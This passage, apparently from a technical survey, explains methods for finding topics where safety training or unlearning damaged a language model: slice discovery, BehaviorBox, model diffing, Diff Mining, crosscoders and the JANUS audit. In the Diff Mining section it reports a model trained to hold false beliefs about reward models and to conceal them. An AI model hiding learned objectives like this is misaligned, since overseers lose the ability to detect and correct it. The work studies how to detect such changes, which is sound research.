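A search that forms groups using *d* might return a slice of 25 of these questions, with 20 of the broken answers and 5 that didn't change. The mean of *d* in the slice is −0.80. All 25 questions are about medicines, so a reader would reasonably conclude that safety training had damaged the model's knowledge of medicines. A developer who then retrained the model on medical questions would be trying to restore knowledge the model hadn't lost.

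The slice exaggerates the damage because it leaves out 375 questions that fit its description, including all 20 whose answers improved. Some of the 20 broken answers may also be noise, since each question was tested only once. Retesting the same 25 questions several times would correct for the noise but not for the missing questions. A fresh sample of questions about medicines would correct for both.

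Checking a description on a fresh sample can also miss real damage if the description is too broad. If the model had become much worse at questions about children's doses and slightly better at everything else about medicines, the average for medicines would still look fine. A narrower description is therefore worth trying when the first one fails the check. But each new attempt is another chance to find apparent damage by chance, so the statistics have to correct for the number of attempts.

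### Measuring the complete group

The remedy is to collect every question that fits the description, including those the model got right, and measure again. Keyword searches are bad at finding all the text that fits a description. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the comments about location. A more elaborate pattern, written after someone had read 30% of those comments, found only 65%.

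Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models instead. The user supplies a phrase such as "Muslim", which the tool turns into a yes-or-no question about each text. In its best automatic version, a strong model answers this question for eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those examples to label the whole dataset. Labelling 6,000 online comments took about 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

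Yang and colleagues tested it on 26 groups whose members were already known. They scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong) and recall (the share of the group that the tool finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average was 72% for the automatic version and 76% when a person helped to write the question. The automatic version averaged only 57% on a set of comments where every group was rare, making up less than 3% of the total. But some of the apparent errors were probably mistakes in the original labels. When the researchers reread 40 texts that the tool had supposedly included by mistake, they thought 24 belonged.

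These imperfect labels were good enough to find weak groups. Models did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all 7, with one false alarm. If a share *p* of the selected questions really belong, then

measured change = *p* × (change in the group) + (1 − *p*) × (change in the questions included by mistake).

If *p* were 60% and the other questions were unaffected, a 30-point loss would look like an 18-point loss. Labelling errors therefore usually make damage look smaller.

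Labelling mistakes can also cause a false alarm. A hate-speech detector was right on 70.6% of the comments about gay people, slightly above its overall average of 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the comments SemSlicer selected for that topic. One possible reason is that SemSlicer also picked up comments about trans people, on which the detector was right only 53% of the time. Questions that a labeller includes by mistake tend to come from neighbouring topics, which safety training may also have damaged.

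After a fine-tune, the complete group should come from a holdout set of questions that the search never used. Otherwise, it will still contain the unlucky answers that led the search to select it. The holdout set has to be large. If a description fits 0.5% of 10,000 holdout questions, the group has only 50 questions, and with a typical standard deviation of 0.5, the average change would have a standard error of about 7 points. For rarer topics, someone would have to write new questions.

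### Descriptions written by language models

Having a model describe the slices is cheaper than paying people to do it, but the descriptions need the same check. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested machine-written captions of Domino's slices on new photographs from the web. Depending on the captioning method, 33% or 62% of the captions were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object. A strong image classifier failed on 7% to 9% of the photographs matching the usable captions, compared with 1.3% for plain captions such as "a photo of a banana". The usable captions therefore pointed to harder photographs, but not to serious weaknesses. For example, one caption clearly described a woman on a chair holding a broom, but the classifier failed on only 10% of the new photographs that matched it.

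People who could test an idea on new photographs and then revise it did far better, with failure rates averaging 28% on the same model. Some of Johnson and colleagues' participants had asked to see how well their descriptions held up on other images.

Another approach forms the groups without using the model's mistakes. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write down the skill each test question requires. They clustered the skills into broad groups, divided those into narrower ones, and only then looked for groups with low accuracy. This removes the zebra problem, because a right answer is as likely as a wrong one to end up in a group.

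EvalTree compared its descriptions of a model's weaknesses with those from a language model that was shown samples of failures and successes. To score both methods, another language model found all the questions in a separate test set that fitted each description. The tested model was consistently less accurate on the questions that fitted EvalTree's descriptions, which means EvalTree identified real weaknesses more precisely. However, EvalTree might miss damage from fine-tuning that affects many skills, such as refusing anything that contains a certain word, because the loss might not show up in any one group.

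Zeng and colleagues also found a case where the obvious conclusion from an accurate description was wrong. On a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of requests about communication in sensitive situations. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. Before calling a group damaged, a developer has to check that its requests are harmless and that the grading is sensible.

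*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on an unlearned model, a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. One language model read 20 pairs of answers from the original and unlearned versions and described how they differed. A second model then used the description to judge which version had written each of a set of answers to new prompts. A description passed if it helped the second model significantly, after correction for the number of descriptions tested.

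None of the 135 descriptions from prompts about personality and values passed. On average, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed for prompts that ask the model to complete a text about a person or other subject, and fewer than one of 15 passed for questions about common misconceptions. The ones that passed mostly described the unlearned model's answers as vaguer, less complete or less accurate. The differences were small, with an average AUC of 0.59 for the text completions, where 0.5 is chance.

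A description can pass this test by helping to tell the models apart, even if part of it is false. For example, a description might include two claims, that the new model leaves answers unfinished and that it gets people's jobs wrong. The first claim could be enough for the description to pass even if the second is false. To measure the damage, a developer would need to test each claim separately and count how often each model makes the mistake.

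Other recent evaluations still measure something closer to coherence. For *ProbeLLM* (2026), annotators checked descriptions of a language model's failures against a few failures from the same cluster. They could tell whether a description fitted those failures, but not how often the model succeeded on similar questions. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for image models, all four practitioners preferred it to an earlier version on coherence, coverage, usefulness and ease of use, but these ratings don't show whether its slices are correct.

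Using a language model as the checker introduces its own errors. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real effect. Newer models probably label more accurately, but the risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where many candidate slices are likely to fall. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%. It is therefore worth having a person read about 100 of the questions and answers before acting on a slice.

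### How much applies to language models

Johnson and colleagues studied 15 students, one small network and five kinds of everyday object, so their percentages can't be used to predict how often a safety team would describe a slice correctly. Experts might do better because they know their subject, or worse because they are quicker to see the pattern they expect. Reading 20 pairs of long answers also takes much more effort than looking at 20 photographs of giraffes, but a topic such as drug interactions may be easier to name than whatever makes a photograph hard for the network.

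The 20-point threshold also works best for large failures. An 8-point drop on medical questions after safety fine-tuning could matter a great deal to users, but a correct description of that slice would have counted as wrong in this study.

The selection problem carries over completely, because the arithmetic is the same for images and text. People also disagree about which text examples fit a description. When Wu and colleagues gave experts the same written description of an error type and asked them to build the group it referred to, the groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors. Two developers could test the same description of damage and get different answers just because they included different questions. A description should therefore come with a rule for borderline cases, written before anyone looks at the scores. Johnson and colleagues did something similar for their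 photographs. For "people feeding a giraffe", they required at least one person in the picture, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.

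## BehaviorBox and model diffing: comparing two language models directly

Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study looked at one model's mistakes. Finding out what a fine-tune did requires comparing two models, and several newer tools for language models do this directly. BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) comes closest to a slice discovery method. It is designed to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another.

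### How BehaviorBox works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A researcher can therefore score a model on existing text by checking how much probability it gave to each word that actually came next. BehaviorBox scores two models this way on the same text, so it needs no test questions and no judge to grade answers.

BehaviorBox represents each word by 770 numbers. Longformer, a separate text encoder, produces 768 of them, which describe the word in its context. The other two are the probabilities that the two models gave to the word. Tjuatja and Neubig call the result a performance-aware embedding. As with Domino, the encoder's many numbers would otherwise outweigh the rest, so BehaviorBox scales up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude. In a trial on a smaller set of text, a weight of 90%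 left 60.5% of the features unused, compared with 4.5% at 70%. At high weights, the features also tended to group words that had a large gap between the models but little else in common.

The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector by adding together a few features from a large dictionary:

feature strengths = the largest entries of max(0, *W* × vector + *b*),

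rebuilt vector = feature strengths × *D* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to bring the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. The dictionary has 3,000 features, and about 50 are active for an average word. A word can therefore belong to several slices, whereas most clustering methods put it mainly in one. This could help if a fine-tune made the model worse both on a topic and on a way of phrasing questions.

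For each feature, BehaviorBox takes the 50 words that activate it most strongly and compares the probabilities the two models give them. It keeps the feature if the median gap between the two probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other. The second rule keeps features made up of rare words, which have low probabilities under both models. An earlier version tested whether the average gap was statistically significant, but this let through features where the supposedly better model often did worse.

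Claude 3.5 Sonnet then decides whether the words form a coherent group, writes a label and checks it in a second pass. The researchers correct or discard bad labels by hand.

### What post-training changed

Tjuatja and Neubig ran BehaviorBox on about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Among other pairs, they compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, and OLMo 2 7B with a version that had preference training. Both kinds of post-training cover much more than safety, so any differences can't be attributed to safety training alone.

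Both models became much worse at predicting this text overall. Perplexity per word rose from 9.9 to 13.9 for Llama and from 9.8 to 12.8 for OLMo. Yet of the 26 features that BehaviorBox found for the Llama pair, 17 favoured the chat model. These are some examples:

| Better model | Kind of text | Median gap in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "By" before a library's name in a source credit | 0.95 |
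| Original | Double commas in parish registers | 0.73 |
| Original | Words for location or movement in stories | 0.23 |
| Chat | Commas before a name in dialogue | 0.15 |
| Chat | "Were" after "if you" | 0.14 |
| Chat | Exclamation marks after emotional statements | 0.10 |

The average hid local gains here, just as it can hide local losses. But the number of features is a poor measure of how much changed. Of the nine features that favoured the original Llama, five concerned library or public-domain credits and three concerned double commas. For OLMo, BehaviorBox found only nine features, seven of which favoured the original model. Comparing two models from different families produced more features than any other kind of comparison, even though their perplexities were almost equal.

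None of the features for either pair concerned refusals or a subject the model had clearly forgotten. Most were about punctuation, formatting and set phrases, which are easy to group because they recur often in almost identical contexts.

The features also have the selection problem from the zebra example. A word's probabilities help determine how strongly it activates a feature, so the top 50 words may exaggerate the gap. Tjuatja and Neubig relied largely on inspecting the results, so it is unclear whether the chat model is better at "if you were" in general or only in those 50 places. Collecting every "if you were" in the text would be an easy way to check. Changing the random seed also produced a partly different set of features. The researchers suggest combining the features from several runs, which would find more real differences but also more false ones.

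The BehaviorBox paper tested whether some features carry over to text that the models write themselves. The test counted eight strings, such as tabs and "https", that BehaviorBox had linked to either Llama 13B or OLMo 13B, in 500 texts from each model. For six of the eight, the model that predicted the string better also wrote it significantly more often. This is good evidence that the features describe how the models actually write, but the test compared two model families, not one model before and after training.

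### What word probabilities can show about damage

Suppose refusal training makes a model refuse a harmless question about medicines 90% of the time, when it used to answer every time. A researcher gives it the question and the text of a helpful 200-word answer. The probability of the first word falls to about a tenth of what it was. But once the answer has begun, the model may predict the other 199 words as well as before. Perplexity over the whole answer then rises by a factor of

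10^(1/200) ≈ 1.012,

or about 1.2%. A severe case of over-refusal has almost disappeared into an average over words.

BehaviorBox works on individual words, so it could in principle find the drop at the start of each answer. But the text would have to contain questions and answers in the model's chat format, because an ordinary web page has no point at which an assistant would refuse. Sampling answers to the questions and counting the refusals is simpler.

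Lost knowledge is easier to detect this way, but the evidence is ambiguous. If the probability of "ammonia" after "never mix bleach with" drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the model may have lost a safety rule, or it may have shifted probability to "acids", which is also correct. A word can also keep a high probability even if the knowledge is lost, because the answer appeared earlier in the text.

Another problem with fixed text is that the model predicts each word from the text's earlier words, so its own mistakes don't carry forward. When a model writes its own answer, one bad word can lead to another until the answer becomes gibberish. In Ko and colleagues' study, the RMU model's virology answers broke down this way, but its word probabilities on a well-written virology article might look much better.

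Still, probabilities have an advantage in a slice search because they can reveal a partial loss that a right-or-wrong score would miss, and the probability of a given word doesn't vary from one sampled answer to the next as that score does. A developer could take harmless questions with trusted answers, mark the words that state the key facts, and use the change in their log probability in place of *d*. The developer would then need to have both models answer the questions in the worst groups to see whether a user would notice a difference.

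### Listing the differences between two models' answers

Model diffing means searching for systematic differences between two models and listing them. Some methods compare the models' internal activity, while others need only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only answers.

One method uses a language model to compare both models' answers to each prompt and list how they differ. An algorithm clusters similar differences, and the language model summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The method drops a cluster if the same model shows the trait in fewer than 65% of the cluster's differences.

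The other method runs both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder trained on that model's internal activity to identify features in each answer. It selects the features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses about how the two models differ.

Both methods worked from answers to 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses by three criteria:

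- generalization, or whether a hypothesis holds on 500 new prompts;
- interestingness, which three language models rated from 1 to 5;
- abstraction level, also rated from 1 to 5, where a claim about a punctuation mark scores low and one about a style of reasoning scores high.

They measured generalization with two numbers. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which a judge, without knowing which model the hypothesis names, picks that model. An earlier measure combined the two, in effect as

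frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Someone looking for a damaged slice would care far more about the first, so it makes sense to report frequency and accuracy separately.

The researchers tested the methods on three pairs of models. Some of the hypotheses were:

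| Pair | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Autoencoder | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Language model | Gives shorter, less detailed answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
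| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Language model | Makes up information | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Language model | Newer version uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Autoencoder | Newer version uses more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate and interesting, but the language model's hypotheses were more abstract. The two descriptions of Gemini's tables scored 3.0 and 1.33 for abstraction. A separate count by the researchers confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen, from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

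The Gemma result is the most relevant to side effects. Both methods missed the behaviour that the training was supposed to produce but found unintended damage, including shorter answers and repetitive text. These problems were common enough that ordinary measurements of length and repetition might also have detected them.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why the assumption about gender had gone unnoticed. The model did make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those 57, both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, so no method could have found the difference there. A fixed test set limits the search for knowledge holes in the same way.

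A rare difference can still show up if it is dramatic enough. Qwen's harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%).

The hypotheses also describe how answers changed, but may not identify which questions were affected. "Refuses more often" could be accurate, yet a developer reading it would not learn that the new refusals are about household poisons. Finding that out requires grouping the questions first and then comparing the models within each group.

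Kempf and colleagues tried a third approach, in which they looked for the points in an answer where two models' next-token predictions differ most. On the Gemini pair, they mostly found formatting differences, such as whether a formula begins with one dollar sign or two, which is consistent with the BehaviorBox results. Comparing models word by word seems to work well for discovering changes in form but poorly for discovering changes in what a model knows or is willing to discuss.

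### Traces of a fine-tune in unrelated text

Diff Mining also uses next-token predictions, but it gets more out of them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the two models' scores for every token in the vocabulary, including those that were very unlikely to come next. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. For each token *v* after a piece of text *x*, the method calculates

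Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before.

It does this at each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 ordinary documents and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position. The result is the set of tokens that appear most often in these lists.

The method works because fine-tuning on a subject slightly raises the scores of related words, even where they make no sense. After training on false facts about baking cakes, including that bakers should use frozen butter, a model gave higher scores to words such as "Frozen" and "Professional" in unrelated web text. When a model had learned two subjects, cakes and comments in computer code, a method for finding topics in documents separated the words by subject fairly well.

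In a harder test, the researchers used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model had then been trained further to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, and it contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

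That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers already knew the beliefs they were matching words to. They linked "math" to a belief that reward models prefer answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. Someone who saw only the word "math" would be unlikely to guess that. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the list as a set of leads to investigate, and it should be read that way.

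This approach is attractive for finding damage because the documents don't have to be about the damaged topic. It could suggest subjects for new questions, which would partly get around the limits of a fixed test set. The choice of text still matters. Colour words rose to the top on multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" rose on school mathematics problems.

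However, Diff Mining counts only the tokens that fine-tuning boosted. For a refusal-trained model, these might well be "sorry" and "cannot", and the developer would learn nothing new. Unlearning is supposed to make some words less likely, so the natural change is to count the largest decreases too. Kocher and colleagues didn't report doing this.

Both lists would be worth reading, because suppressing a word can boost related words. In another of their tests, a model had learned never to say "smile", and its most boosted tokens included "selfies" and "photographs". Neither list would show whether the model's answers had got worse, so a developer would still have to write questions on the suggested subjects and test both versions on them.

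### Using a few human labels to collect a group

These searches tend to return a few examples from a group that may be much larger. Active slice discovery can find the rest by learning from a person's labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on online comments from Jigsaw, a public dataset for training toxicity detectors.

They compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B's internal features. The raw version is the list of numbers from the model's second-to-last layer. The other passes the last layer's numbers through a sparse autoencoder. For the group of comments that people had marked "disagree", the best results were:

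| Features | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Small neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Autoencoder | Small neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Autoencoder | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result used only 2% of the about 12,500 available labels. Raw features did better with the neural network, and autoencoder features did better with the linear classifier. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached on the test data, so a developer who had to choose the settings in advance would probably get somewhat lower accuracy.

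Having the person label the comments the classifier was least certain of worked better than using random comments or a varied set.

People had defined all of these groups beforehand, so the study doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown one. The method would be more useful after a search has turned up a possible group. If a cluster of new refusals seemed to be about children's doses, someone could label 250 questions and use the classifier to collect every question on the subject, including those the model still answers. When a short phrase describes the group, a tool like SemSlicer can do this without any labels. Labels would help most with groups that are hard to put into words, but such groups also seem to need more labels.

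### Which features to cluster

A search for damage can use features from the model before or after fine-tuning, or from a separate text encoder. As with medical images, this choice could determine which failures the search finds.

The original model's features are a sensible choice for unlearning, because that model could still answer the damaged questions and so must have represented their subjects reasonably well. But its features may give little weight to something that matters only to the new model. If refusal training taught the new model to react to a harmless phrase such as "step by step", the original model's features may not group questions by that phrase, and the new refusals would be scattered across topics.

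The fine-tuned model's features have roughly the opposite strengths. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* suggests that the new refusals may form a visible group. However, two topics that the model refuses for the same reason could then merge into one slice. After RMU, the features of harmless virology questions may have moved far from their normal position, which would make the questions easy to separate from the rest of a test but hard to tell apart by subject.

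A separate encoder, such as the Longformer in BehaviorBox, doesn't change when the language model does, so it is the easiest choice for comparing several fine-tunes. Its groups are also likely to follow topics that a person can name. But it can miss details of form that affect the language model, such as the capital letter in "Challenger" in Peleg and colleagues' test, because some encoders convert all text to lower case.

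It is also possible to combine the features of both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' internal activity at once, with one dictionary of features and a separate set of weights for rebuilding each model. The relative size of those weights shows which model a feature belongs to:

share for model A = size of weights for A / (size for A + size for B).

A share near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. Features used by only one model could show what a fine-tune added or removed, but Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that crosscoders tend to learn shared features first and may neglect the differences. This is because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one model.

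They fixed this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this version found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small, but it also usually reported more false differences. That trade-off is reasonable for a safety check if someone tests each reported difference afterwards.

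Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with an unrelated model, a version of Qwen. They weren't looking for refusals, but they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. This shows that comparing models' internal activity can reveal a refusal mechanism without a targeted search, though not that it can identify which harmless questions the mechanism affects.

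No study has compared these choices on a safety fine-tune. Until one does, running the search with all three basic sets of features would be prudent, and it takes little extra work once both models have answered the questions. A slice that appears with only one set may still be real, so it should be tested along with the other slices.

### Has anyone run the direct test?

No published study seems to have applied a slice discovery method to a model's answers before and after refusal training or unlearning, then checked whether the slices were damaged. This may be partly because most of these methods came from image classification. *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to choose regression tests for language-model systems, notes that an earlier slice method for text, EDisa, works only on classification data and on models that read text without generating it.

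The closest work that compares models' answers is the Harry Potter unlearning test by Pope and colleagues, who grouped the prompts before looking for differences. For text completions and questions about misconceptions, they embedded the prompts with a separate encoder and clustered them. Model diffing needs this kind of grouping to identify where a change occurred.

But they didn't score the answers or rank the clusters by how much worse the new model had become, and their results show little sign of a slice. Descriptions that passed the check on text completions distinguished the models with an average AUC of 0.59 in their own cluster and 0.55 in the others, so more than half of their small advantage over guessing carried over to other subjects. Selection may explain part of the remaining gap, because a description had to do well in its own cluster to pass. The unlearned model seems to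 have become slightly vaguer across subjects, at least for this kind of prompt.

The method can detect large changes. When Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personalities, at least one description identified the personality in every run. But such an instruction affects nearly every answer, so this is weak evidence that the method would find damage limited to one topic. A test on edited facts is more encouraging. After researchers changed ten facts in a Llama model, including some connected with Albania, the model began mentioning Albania, Belarus and the USSR in answers about unrelated topics, while a standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

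*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to predicting where unlearning would cause damage. The researchers used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then trained a standard crosscoder on each model's internal activity before and after unlearning, using about 200 million tokens of general text. A language model described the features that had changed and gave each a subject label. The researchers compared these labels with the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen, and reported accuracies of 96%, 98% and 92%, against 47% for random guessing.

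Those figures are hard to interpret. If scores had fallen on only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects, a method that named no subjects would be 89% accurate. In another experiment, on a model trained to write insecure code, their method was 92% accurate but found only 63% of the affected subjects. The comparison with random guessing in that experiment is also odd. Guessing had a precision of 100%, which should happen only if every subject got worse, but their method's precision of 91.5% means that some subjects did not.

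MMLU's subjects also have labels, so a developer could find the damaged ones more reliably by scoring each subject separately. Kassem and colleagues' method would be more valuable on subjects that no benchmark covers, but checking it there would require new questions.

A direct test is already possible because Zephyr-7B and its RMU version are both public, and Ko and colleagues' questions show that the damage includes harmless topics close to virology. A researcher could write several thousand open-ended questions across many subjects, have both versions answer each one several times, and run Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD on the changes in score without giving them the subject labels. The known damage near virology would serve as a partial answer key, and a method that missed it would be a poor choice for finding subtler damage.

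## The JANUS audit: telling real slices from chance

A search for damaged slices ranks groups, so one of them always comes first, even if the fine-tune did no damage. Before repairing a slice, a developer needs to know whether its loss is larger than chance would produce in a search of that size. JANUS is a procedure that checks this for a language model's errors.

### Fifty-seven subjects at once

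The problem arises even when the groups already have labels. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, made the model Yi-6B-Chat forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Its score on WMDP fell from 51.0% to 28.3%, while MMLU fell only from 61.9% to 60.3%. They also published the score for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, including these:

| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 72.0% | 23.0% | −49.0 |
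| Virology | 47.0% | 31.3% | −15.7 |
| High school biology | 77.7% | 67.7% | −10.0 |
| Professional medicine | 67.3% | 58.1% | −9.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 72.8% | 67.6% | −5.3 |
| Logical fallacies | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| High school European history | 75.8% | 78.8% | +3.0 |
| High school physics | 35.1% | 40.4% | +5.3 |

The result for computer security can't be luck, because the model now does no better than guessing among four options. The next three subjects are close to the forgotten material, so a tester could have named them in advance. These four subjects make up 6% of MMLU's questions but account for about 60% of the net loss of correct answers. Hu and colleagues describe the model's general knowledge as effectively maintained, which is true of the average but not of these subjects.

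Clinical knowledge and logical fallacies are much harder to judge. Physics rose by as much as clinical knowledge fell, and forgetting about pathogens presumably didn't teach the model physics, so a change of this size may be chance. A plausible explanation, such as forgetting biology damaging clinical knowledge, is weak evidence because someone could invent one for logical fallacies too. The scores for clinical knowledge, logical fallacies and European history have standard errors of about 3 points. If the scores before and after were independent, the drop in clinical knowledge would be 1.3 times its standard error. About five of the 57 subjects would show a drop at least that large, relative to their own standard errors, even if unlearning had changed nothing.

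For the same reason, having the largest drop on the list is weak evidence that unlearning harmed a subject. If unlearning had harmed no subject and each change had a standard error of 5 points, the largest of the 57 drops would still average 11 or 12 points. Computer security stands out because it fell by 49 points.

The two scores aren't independent, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the published table doesn't include. Clinical knowledge has 265 questions, so the model had a net loss of 14 right answers. If 23 answers went from right to wrong and 9 went from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a loss that large about 1% of the time. If the counts were 40 and 26, it would do so about 5% of the time.

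Even 1% is weak evidence when there are 57 subjects to choose from. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the two usual corrections. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each subject would need a probability below 0.05/57, or about 0.09%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Neither corrects the reported effect size, which tends to be too large because the subject was selected for its large effect.

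### How JANUS works

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, designed JANUS to check a list of yes-or-no properties, which they call descriptors. A descriptor might be "the question is longer than the median". The auditor has to fix the list, or the rule that generates it, before looking at the errors. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Divide the test examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
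2. For each descriptor, calculate its lift on the discovery set, which is the error rate on examples with the property minus the error rate on the others.
3. Create decoys by picking descriptors at random and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the examples. A decoy has the same group sizes as the original descriptor but no real connection to the errors.
4. Use the decoys to set a threshold, and keep every descriptor whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
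5. Recalculate the lift of each remaining descriptor on the holdout set. Report it only if both groups are large enough, the direction is the same and the difference is at least 10 percentage points.

The threshold comes from an estimate of how many descriptors would pass by luck. For a possible threshold *τ*,

estimated false share = (*L* / *K*) × *D*(*τ*) / max(1, *R*(*τ*)).

Here *L* is the number of real descriptors, *K* is the number of decoys, and *R*(*τ*) and *D*(*τ*) are the numbers of each that reach the threshold *τ*. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is 10% or less. Suppose 6 of 10 descriptors and 8 of 200 decoys have a lift of at least 25 points. At the decoys' rate, we would expect 0.4 of the 10 descriptors to reach that threshold by chance. The estimate is therefore 0.4/6, or about 7%, so a threshold of 25 points would be acceptable.

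### Six patterns in a controlled audit

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS where they knew what to expect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 160 questions about tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. In half of the questions, finding a project's code took one lookup. In the other half it took three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model answered 102 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten descriptors:

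| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Lift, discovery | Lift, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
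| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

In several errors, the model stopped partway and gave the vendor's or subsidiary's key instead of the code.

Five of the six descriptors involve a long chain, and Repantis and colleagues sensibly count them as one pattern. The descriptor that combines long chains with flattened tables shows how misleading a confirmed description can be. The model made errors on 57.5% of long-chain questions with flattened tables, but the totals imply 72.5% for those with ordinary tables. Flattening the tables therefore didn't make long-chain questions harder, and the combination was confirmed only because it included a long chain. Someone who saw only that result might waste time reformatting tables.

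*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) gives a similar warning about clinical trials, where the characteristic a subgroup is named for may only correlate with whatever changes the treatment's effect. After a fine-tune, a developer should compare each confirmed slice with the broader slices that contain it. If performance fell no more on questions about children's medicines than on questions about medicines in general, the slice's description shouldn't mention children.

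### No confirmed patterns on two public benchmarks

Repantis and colleagues then ran JANUS on two benchmarks whose true patterns were unknown. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long documents. JANUS tested 7 descriptors on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none passed even the discovery stage.

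An ordinary search with SliceLine gave a very different impression. SliceLine looks for combinations of recorded properties with high error rates. As *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains, it starts with groups defined by one property, discards those below a minimum size, and ranks the rest by a score that weighs error rate against size. It then does the same with combinations of two properties, then three, up to a chosen limit. To save time, it skips narrower versions of any group it has ruled out, since any part of a group that is too small is also too small.

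On LongBench, SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. On MuSiQue, it found groups with error rates of 55% to 57%, compared with 44% overall. The LongBench group with the 93% error rate had shorter documents, questions that shared many words with the document, and few phrases that looked like names.

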